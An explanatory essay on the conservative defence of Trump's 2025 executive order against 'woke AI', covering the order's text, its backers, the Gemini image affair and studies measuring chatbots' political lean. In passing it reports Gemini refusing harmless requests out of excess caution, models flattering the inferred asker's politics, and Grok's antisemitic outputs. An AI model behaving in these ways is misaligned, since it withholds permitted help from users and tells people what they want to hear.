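# The conservative case for Trump's order against "woke AI"

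## What the order says and who defended it

Supporters of Executive Order 14319 say it stops the US government from buying AI systems whose makers have put ideology ahead of accuracy, without interfering with accuracy or honest work to improve it. President Donald Trump signed the order, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a mostly pejorative word for progressive ideas about race, sex and identity. Conservatives apply it especially to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, which aim to recruit and support people from groups that have faced discrimination.

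Agencies are still putting the order into practice. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent them instructions in December 2025 (Hickok, 2026). Harper (2026) reported in October 2026 that the Defense Department had issued its own guidance on AI procurement.

### How developers shape a model's answers

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Nobody writes its answers in advance. The Spokesman-Review describes chatbots as making predictions based on probability, so two people who type the same question may get very different replies, depending on their earlier chats and the version they use. A single strange answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

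Developers can still push the answers in one direction or another. They begin by choosing the training data, the books, web pages and other text from which the model learns. This data can introduce a slant without anyone intending it. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, said in remarks carried by The American Bazaar that models "reflect the data they're trained on", including the biases in human language.

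The developer then shapes the model's behavior, including its tone, refusals and values, in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people or other AI systems compare sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Somebody has to decide what the graders should prefer, and some companies write those decisions down. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, has published a "constitution" for its models, which matters to the conservative case.

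A developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code, specifically instructions to be "maximally based" (slang for holding strong opinions even if they are troubling) and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Grok is hardly an example of woke AI, but the episode supports part of the conservative complaint, that a few words from a developer can change the politics of a chatbot's output.

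### The text of the order

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), takes up three pages of the Federal Register. Its purpose clause starts from the premise that Americans will need reliable outputs from AI. It says that ideological biases or social agendas in a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies and an "existential threat to reliable AI".

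For AI, the drafters give DEI a definition much wider than its workplace sense. It covers:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's outputs;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory (a school of thought that treats racism as part of the structure of law and institutions), "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality (the idea that race, sex and other categories combine in their effects) and systemic racism;
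- discriminating by race or sex.

Suppressing facts makes a model inaccurate by definition, but incorporating a concept such as systemic racism does not obviously do so, since a model can accurately explain what scholars mean by the term.

The order then gives three examples of bad outputs without naming any company. When users asked one model for pictures of the Pope, Vikings or America's founders, it produced figures of the wrong race or sex. The order attributes this to training that put DEI requirements first "at the cost of accuracy". Another model would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone (refer to them by the wrong gender) even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The altered historical figures match images that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024,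 for which Google apologized.

Two of these examples concern pictures, but the order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". It leaves open whether agencies should apply the same rules to other kinds of model, and instructs OMB to set out the factors that agency heads should weigh.

Under section 3, agency heads may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to answer truthfully when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must also put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the reliable information on a subject is incomplete or conflicting.

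The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only dogma the order names is DEI. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgments are prompted by the user or "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a speech in favor of affirmative action if a user asks for one.

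The word "intentionally" narrows this ban a good deal. A political lean that a model picked up from its training data, and that no one at the company wanted, does not clearly fall under it. The disclosure terms narrow it further, because OMB's guidance must let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, the guidance must also avoid making them hand over model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds.

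The order applies to federal purchasing. It says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace", but that as a buyer it has an "obligation not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It says it builds on an order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump signed in December 2020, during his first term.

Agencies enforce the two principles through their contracts with vendors. Each new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with them. If a vendor does not comply and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of decommissioning the system. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable. OMB had 120 days to write guidance that would account for technical limitations, give vendors latitude in how they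 comply, and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems.

### The rollout in July 2025

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House also released its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Most of them concern things like deregulation, data centers and research. The plan, as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier LLMs (the most advanced ones) "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". "Top-down" bias comes from decisions that people at the company make, which fits the order's use of the word "intentionally".

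The same part of the plan recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. This is harder to reconcile with the language of neutrality. The framework does not govern what a chatbot may say about the climate, but climate change is a scientific subject, and the administration proposed removing it from a guidance document on the day it promised to put scientific inquiry first.

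Trump spoke that afternoon at a summit in Washington hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, a technology policy group. He signed three orders there; the other two dealt with building AI infrastructure and exporting American AI. He pitched the order differently from its drafters, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). Americans, he said, "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". He accused President Biden of having made DEI a guiding principle of AI development and promised that the government would now deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". He also urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". That appeal went well beyond federal purchasing, but it had no legal force.

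An aide who introduced the order at the signing described it in terms closer to its text. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reports that he wanted models "that give accurate information and accurate answers" and that do not embrace "wokeism and critical race theory".

The most careful statement of the aim came from David Sacks, then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, on a call with reporters. As Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reported, Sacks said that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, would draft contract language holding vendors to "a standard of truthfulness". They would have to seek accuracy and not sacrifice it to ideological bias. On which ideology he had in mind, he said that "really DEI is the main one". (The agency did issue a contract clause for AI purchases in autumn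 2026, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.)

Vice President JD Vance had raised the issue five months before the order, at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the third of his four main points was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias" and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, quotes Vance's example of image generators that presented George Washington as black and America's First World War soldiers as women. Vance called the episode ridiculous but said the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free from such bias. He also warned against excessive regulation of AI, and a purchasing rule lets the administration pursue both aims, at least in theory.

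The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes the order in two ways. It says that biased outputs come "at the cost of accuracy" and erode public trust in AI. It also places the order in a series of measures against DEI in federal contracting, aviation, the foreign service and school discipline. The conservative case depends on the first description, which is about quality, but critics can cite the second from the same document.

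### Who made the case

Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, had been attacking "woke AI" for more than a year before Trump signed the order, and Fortune (2025) traces much of his criticism to the Gemini images. Axios credits him and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, with designing the order. Sacks is no longer czar; Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

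Sacks wrote on X that when it came to defining "woke", there was "only one person to call: Chris Rufo". Rufo is a conservative activist at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote in its magazine, City Journal, that Sacks had asked him several weeks before the signing how to define "woke AI" and which principles could keep the government from buying it.

Rufo's answer is the fullest statement of the argument by anyone who helped shape the order. He begins by claiming that AI companies "deliberately select the values" behind their chatbots' responses. Those values enter mostly through training and standing instructions, not through the "code base" as he says. His example is Anthropic's constitution, which he says draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and several concepts from critical race theory. He concludes that Anthropic has what many consider the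 most left-leaning AI, but he cites no measurement for that ranking.

He then concedes, as many defenders of neutrality would not, that "the choice of values is inevitable" and that the only question is which values the programmers will select. Companies remain free to choose any ideology, but the government will buy only models that are truth-seeking and neutral. Because the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms, he expects its contract terms to "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". He also wants models in line with "America's national interests", a phrase that appears in neither of the order's two principles.

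The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, endorsed the Action Plan in a release on 23 July but did not mention the order on woke AI, although it often appears among the order's backers. The release quoted Wesley Hodges, acting director of the foundation's technology center, praising the plan and its emphasis that American AI "must be developed free of ideological bias" (Heritage Foundation, 2025). Hodges had welcomed Vance's Paris speech in similar terms in February, so he clearly sympathizes with the order's goal.

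Other conservatives defended the order itself. In *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, a commentator at the website Legal Insurrection who is also an academy fellow at Heritage argued that even a slight slant in AI has consequences far beyond one search result or image. She therefore called efforts to keep publicly funded AI accurate and balanced "essential".

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative watchdog group Media Research Center, supported the order by citing the center's own studies, which it said had repeatedly found a leftist bias in chatbots.

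### The argument in four premises

These defenders differ in tone and emphasis, but their statements fit together into one argument for the order. It has four premises, all necessary for the conclusion.

1. Developers build ideology into their models. Deliberate choice is essential here, because the neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers encode "intentionally". Evidence that chatbots lean left does not settle the matter unless it also shows where the lean comes from.

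2. This ideology distorts factual answers. The order's three examples are meant to establish the point, but three striking failures cannot show how often models get facts wrong for ideological reasons, or whether the fault persists in newer models.

3. The two principles remove the distortion without imposing another ideology. Rufo's own view that no developer can avoid choosing values makes this harder to defend, since neutrality may turn out to be one more choice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit civil liberties group, called it an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn to its own ideological ends.

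4. A government may set this condition as a buyer. Any customer can insist on an accurate product, and the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. The difficulty is that Rufo and Trump both hoped to change the industry as a whole, and a purchasing rule with that aim needs more justification than a customer's ordinary preference.

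## The claim that AI companies build ideology into their models

The first two premises are that developers put ideology into their models on purpose and that it makes factual answers worse. Supporters rely on a Google scandal from February 2024 and on studies of political lean, which is a measured tendency of a model's answers to favor one political side, whatever the cause. But a model can lean left without anyone at the company wanting it to, and without getting any facts wrong.

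### What happened with Gemini

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to create images of people. Within weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate results. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* lists female popes, a black man who appeared to represent George Washington, and black and Asian men and women as Nazi-era German soldiers. Gizmodo (2024) also mentions black Vikings. Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people.

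Google at first defended the principle behind the feature. Its product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said the company designed its image tools "to reflect our global user base", as Reason (2024) reported. But on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from producing images of people, and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai then wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", according to Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (2024).

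Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Google's search and advertising businesses, gave the official explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). One of the two faults he described was in how Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Google did this because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so it also affected pictures of popes.

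The other fault was that the model became much more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan apologized that the feature had not worked well, and wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any particular group.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives another reason for the tuning. Image generators learn from pictures that carry the biases of the culture that made them, and companies try to compensate by rewriting users' requests to ask for more variety. The article also says the refusals looked like a bug rather than a policy.

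### Which part was deliberate

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump supporter, believes the images were deliberate. "It's 100% intentional," he told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, according to UnHerd. "That's how you get black George Washington at Google." He said that large groups of people at AI companies decide on policies, write them down and encode them in the systems. During the affair, Paul Graham of the startup investor Y Combinator had similarly called the images "a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture", in a post that Reason quoted. Rufo, in his claim about chosen values, extends the charge to the whole industry.

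Andreessen is right that Google chose the diversity tuning, as its own executives said. People who call the affair a random glitch leave this out.

The evidence that Google deliberately falsified history is much weaker. In the remarks that UnHerd quotes, Andreessen infers intent from the images and from his view of how company policy teams work. But the images are evidence against intent, because a company that wanted to promote minorities would probably not depict them as Nazi soldiers. A blanket preference for variety, with no check on context, would produce such images. Raghavan had an interest in denying intent, but his account explains the odd results better than Andreessen's does.

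A more defensible version of the charge is about priorities. Google took care that its image generator would show diverse football players, and apparently took less care over how the same setting would change images of popes. Priorities like these can make images inaccurate even if nobody intends it, and the order's complaint about such images requires only that. The charge is harder to fit under the order's neutrality principle, which covers judgments that developers "intentionally" encode.

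The affair also does not show that such failures are typical. It involved one feature of one product, which Google withdrew about three weeks after launch, well over a year before Trump signed the order. Critics can fairly say that public ridicule had already corrected the problem. Supporters can reply that Google acted quickly because anyone can spot a black George Washington. Few people will notice that an answer about the minimum wage gives three arguments for one side and one for the other. David Rozado, whose studies conservatives often cite, expects political bias to appear mostly in this subtler form, in long, open-ended answers.

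### How researchers measure lean

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, tested 20 chat models with four methods.

- He compared their wording with speeches in Congress. He took 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "tax increases" for Republicans, and counted them in thousands of texts that the models wrote about policy and public figures. Every chat model's wording was closer to that of the Democrats.
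- He had another model, GPT-4o mini, label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The label was mostly "left-leaning" for all the chat models.
- He used the same model to rate the tone of what the chat models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. On average they wrote more positively about those on the left.
- He gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each. The chat models scored left of center on average, on both economic and social questions.

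None of these methods is perfect. Rozado tested the first on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and his scores correlated strongly (0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. But he concedes that phrases Democrats favor, such as "health insurance", may just be more common in everyday English. Quizzes are unlike ordinary chatbot use, and some models decline to answer them, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did when Brookings researchers quizzed seven chatbots. The strength of Rozado's report is that its four methods have different weaknesses but point in the same direction.

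Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had 10,007 Americans compare answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, which produced 180,126 judgments. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant at all eight companies and Democrats at seven. Democrats' agreement is probably the best evidence that the lean is more than a conservative complaint.

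AI companies have also tested their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats' policy. An AI grader then checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The test separately measures how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views.

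Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the test conditions were not quite the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

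Hall objects to companies grading themselves. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that a model with a political bias may not recognize it, and that AI graders often disagree with what real Americans perceive. Anthropic checked its main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of a sample. Where they differed, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A conservative who asks for an essay and gets a polite evasion would reasonably call that bias.

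OpenAI built a similar test from about 500 questions on 100 topics. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that strongly liberal prompts tended to draw more biased answers than strongly conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller in GPT-5. OpenAI reported that bias arose mainly with emotionally charged prompts. MRC Free Speech America (2025) replied that OpenAI's definition of bias was too narrow, because its own researchers had drawn biased answers with neutral questions. For example, they asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, and told the chatbot to answer in one word before explaining. The wording is neutral between the parties, but the one-word limit rules out a balanced first answer.

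In June 2026, The Washington Post asked newer models political questions directly. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

These tests do not rank the companies in the same order:

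| Test | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025: rank among 20 models (1 = least biased) | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 19 | GPT-4o: 17 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 6 | Grok Beta: 2 |
| Public judgments, May 2025, in Harrison | Least slanted | Most slanted | – | Second most slanted |
| Anthropic, November 2025: even-handedness | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | GPT-5: 89% | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Grok 4: 96% |
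| Washington Post, June 2026, in The Decoder: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | GPT-5.5: 80% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% | Grok 4.3: 40% |

Some of the differences must come from changes in the models, and Google's may have become more balanced. The tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue for abolition when asked for its view, so it can score well on paired prompts while giving many one-sided answers to direct questions. An agency that wanted a neutral model would have to decide which kind of neutrality it cared about.

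### Where the lean comes from

The strongest evidence that companies cause the lean is a comparison between chat models and base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. Rozado found a much milder left lean in the six base models he tested, which suggests that post-training adds to it. He cautions that base models often produce incoherent text, which makes their lean hard to measure. He also writes that a lean that arises in post-training need not be deliberate. The people who grade sample answers may follow the norms of their own culture, or guess at what their employer wants.

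The milder lean in base models presumably comes from the training data. Rozado points to Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing, whose authors lean left on average, according to studies he cites. But he thinks these make up only a small part of the data, and he leaves the question open.

Two chatbots from companies that oppose "woke" AI have tested as left-leaning, which makes deliberate bias harder to believe as an explanation. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but Free Systems reports that when the public-judgment study was rerun in late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of all. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but in the Washington Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Neither company can have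 wanted this, so a left lean can arise without anyone choosing it. The Decoder suggests that Grok probably learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their outputs.

One result in the Post's test does look deliberate. Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning, in line with Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that someone at xAI had intervened. If so, this confirms the conservative point that companies can steer a model on a chosen topic, although here xAI steered it to the right.

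Another explanation is that models adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 many questions from political quizzes and opinion surveys. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

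Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When told nothing about the person, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the lean in such tests reflects a guess about the tester, whom the models usually took to be a researcher or pollster. They still regard the default lean as real. Because a single sentence can reverse the lean, their result is evidence against the claim that developers planted a fixed ideology, but it does not rule out that developers' choices produced the default.

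In everyday use this effect seems to be much smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users who asked the same questions just before the November midterms, first with the chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations on and then with it off. With memory on, answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. This is evidence for the supporters' claim that political bias in chatbots is subtle, though here its direction depended on the user's party.

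Company documents offer more direct evidence of intent, and Anthropic's describe an attempt at balance. Anthropic says the traits it has trained Claude on since early 2024 include answering so that people could identify it as neither "a conservative nor liberal" and acknowledging the importance of traditional values and institutions. A company may fail to meet its published aims, or describe them flatteringly. But Rufo takes Anthropic's constitution as proof that the company chose its model's values, and by the same standard these traits are proof that it tried to make the model neutral.

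A better argument for supporters is that companies can easily change the lean. Rozado notes that fairly cheap further training can move a model left, right or to the center, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. A company that knows about the lean and leaves it in place is responsible for it in some sense. This is a weaker charge than Andreessen's, though, and it is doubtful that leaving a lean in place counts as "intentionally" encoding it.

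### Whether the lean makes answers wrong

The second premise, that ideology distorts factual answers, has much less evidence. None of the tests of political lean checks whether the models' answers are true. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, so their results cannot show factual error. The Decoder points out that on some of The Washington Post's topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer could be accurate.

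A model can also fail by being too neutral. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall uses this example in Free Systems to show that neutrality can conflict with truth, and adds that Google quickly fixed the problem.

Supporters could argue that one-sidedness is a kind of inaccuracy. Harrison gives an example in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the death penalty should end because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Someone who relied on it would understand the debate poorly, even if every statement in it were true. This is a reasonable complaint about quality, and it probably applies to many more answers than the complaint about the Gemini images does.

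But the order refers to truthfulness and historical accuracy, and supporters still rely mainly on the Gemini images as evidence that ideology makes models state falsehoods. A direct test would be to ask current models factual questions with well-established answers, some awkward for the left and some for the right, and compare the error rates. More errors on questions where the truth favors conservatives would be evidence for the second premise, which now lacks it.

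## What supporters mean by truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The third premise is that the order's two principles remove ideological distortion without putting another ideology in its place. Whether they do depends on a few short phrases that supporters read differently. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the order mainly requires disclosure, while Rufo thinks it keeps certain ideas out of government software.

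### Truth-seeking

The principle first requires truthful answers to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", so a model can write a short story about a female pope on request without violating it. An article from George Mason University (2025) makes the same distinction in discussing the Gemini images: many had artistic merit, but Gemini appeared to present them as fact. The word "analysis" is harder to apply. An analysis of the minimum wage contains facts about jobs and prices, but also judgments about which effects matter most, which nobody can check for truth.

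Models must also "prioritize" accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The order says DEI displaces truth "in favor of preferred outcomes", so supporters can read this requirement to mean that facts should take priority when they conflict with a developer's social aims, and that the developer may otherwise keep those aims.

Under this reading, the order should not push companies to abandon work against racial and gender bias in AI where that work makes answers more accurate. A developer who finds that a model makes more mistakes about African history than about European history, and adds better sources, is seeking truth in the order's sense. This answers a common worry about the order, which pushes companies to abandon years of work against such bias, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star. But the order does not expressly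 protect work that improves accuracy, so a nervous company might drop it anyway.

The last clause requires models to admit uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Without the word "reliable", anyone could turn a settled question into an open one by disputing it. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations on AI, asked in Michigan Public whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political. The evidence for the vaccine is strong, and under this principle a model should report it accurately whether or not the subject is considered political.

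The order does not specify who decides which information is reliable, so in practice the agency buying the model will have to decide. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings fellow quoted in the same report, worries that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning. An official who shared that view could use the clause to demand that a model express doubt about well-established facts.

### Ideological neutrality

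Truth-seeking applies to a model's answers, whatever the developer intended. The neutrality principle focuses more on what developers do. It covers only judgments that they encode "intentionally", which gives supporters an answer to people who say bias is unavoidable. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, held a panel called *Is AI Woke, in What Ways, and Should We Worry?* that asked whether models that learn from the internet must have some political bias. An agency does not need to settle that question to apply the principle. If two models gave the same left-leaning answer about gun control, and only one developer had sought such answers, only that developer's model would breach the principle.

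The principle allows deliberate ideological judgments if the user asks for them or if they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Chilson's reading depends on the words "readily accessible". He told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". As he understands it, developers only have to disclose any deliberate methods they use to guide the model, which he called "pretty light touch, frankly". The order's text supports his reading, since it describes neutrality as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and lets vendors meet it by disclosing documents.

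OMB's instructions to agencies are also close to Chilson's reading. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Russell Vought, OMB's director, mostly tells agencies to collect paperwork. They must at least request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. Vought lists no forbidden concepts, and he notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

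However, these documents go to the agency, while the principle refers to what the end user can readily see. Even if a procurement officer has a copy of the system prompt, the clerk who uses the chatbot may know nothing about it.

Rufo describes a stricter rule. He wrote in City Journal that the federal government would not do business with companies whose models "will result in" the things that the order lists under DEI, including the incorporation of concepts such as systemic racism. That would be a ban on content, whether or not the developer disclosed it. Chilson says instead that the order does not require or prohibit any particular output. Chilson has the better reading, because the list appears in the order's statement of purpose and not among its requirements. But the neutrality principle uses the term DEI, and an official who preferred Rufo's version could argue that the term covers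 the whole list.

### A hidden instruction to diversify pictures

The two principles can give different answers. Suppose a developer's system prompt, which users cannot see, tells a model to vary the race and sex of the people in every picture. This example is only an illustration, because the order is mandatory only for text models, and Vought tells agencies to apply his guidance to image generators only "where practicable".

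If a user asks for a historical picture of the Founding Fathers and gets a group that includes black and Asian men, the picture is false and fails truth-seeking, even if the developer never thought about historical figures. It probably fails neutrality as well, because the developer deliberately instructed the model to vary the people it shows, and the user neither asked for that instruction nor knew about it. It is less clear whether a preference for variety is an "ideological" judgment, since Google gave a practical reason for its own tuning. Supporters would reply that the order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

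The user then asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a black woman. The picture contains nothing false, so it meets the truth-seeking principle. The Star notes that image generators tend to favor lighter-skinned people by default, so over many pictures the instruction might even improve accuracy by bringing the mix of doctors closer to that of the real profession. An instruction that required equal numbers from every group, however, would introduce a new error.

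The neutrality principle, though, applies to the picture of the doctor as much as to the one of the Founding Fathers, because the instruction is still deliberate and hidden. Supporters who consider that instruction ideological therefore have to object to a picture with nothing wrong in it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order targets only ideology that distorts answers. Their best defense is that people should know when someone is steering what they see, even if the result is harmless. That is reasonable, but it concerns honesty towards users rather than accuracy.

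If the developer publishes the instruction where users can easily find it, the doctor example passes both tests. The Founding Fathers example passes neutrality but still fails truth-seeking, because publishing the instruction does not make the picture accurate. A note beside the picture saying that the model had altered the figures might be enough, since nobody would then take it for history. On Chilson's reading, a company could therefore sell the government a model with an openly progressive system prompt, as long as its factual answers were true, though it is hard to believe that Rufo or Trump intended this.

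The FTC has since proposed a similar test for AI products in general, not just those the government buys. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), reposted by Compliance Alliance, says that steering a model against users' reasonable expectations may be deceptive, but that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about the model's aims. Opponents, including the digital rights group EFF, objected in a joint comment (2026) that the agency would become "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to agencies that apply the truth-seeking principle.

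### Rufo's evidence from Anthropic

Rufo's own argument that no developer can avoid choosing values is a problem for the third premise. The one example he names is Anthropic's constitution. Such documents mattered when the order was being developed, since Rufo said he had helped to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems".

The version of Claude's constitution he cited dates from May 2023. Colwell reproduces its 58 principles in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic's Claude*. Anthropic used them in training to steer Claude towards some answers over others. Most begin with an instruction such as "choose the response that" and then name a quality.

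Rufo is right that the document draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, the basis for eight of its principles. Some of these protect things conservatives care about, including religious freedom, family and property rights. Other principles sound more progressive. Four call for the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western backgrounds, and one of these mentions nations that are less "industrialized, rich, or capitalistic". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company chose principles like the UN's because they "enjoy broad agreement". But American voters may not agree with principles that the world's governments widely accept.

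Rufo's other claim, that the constitution contains "several concepts borrowed from critical race theory", is much weaker. None of the principles mentions the theory. The closest match is a principle favoring fewer stereotypes, "including fewer microaggressions" (small everyday slights against minorities). Anthropic adapted it from rules the AI company DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. A conservative can fairly object to "microaggressions", but it is only one word. Several principles also favor the least racist or sexist answer, but people can oppose racism without accepting a particular theory of how it works, and the order itself condemns discrimination by race or sex.

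Anthropic replaced this document in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants people "across the political spectrum" to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and not volunteer political opinions. It should also stay accurate on politically sensitive topics and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Much of this resembles what supporters of the order want.

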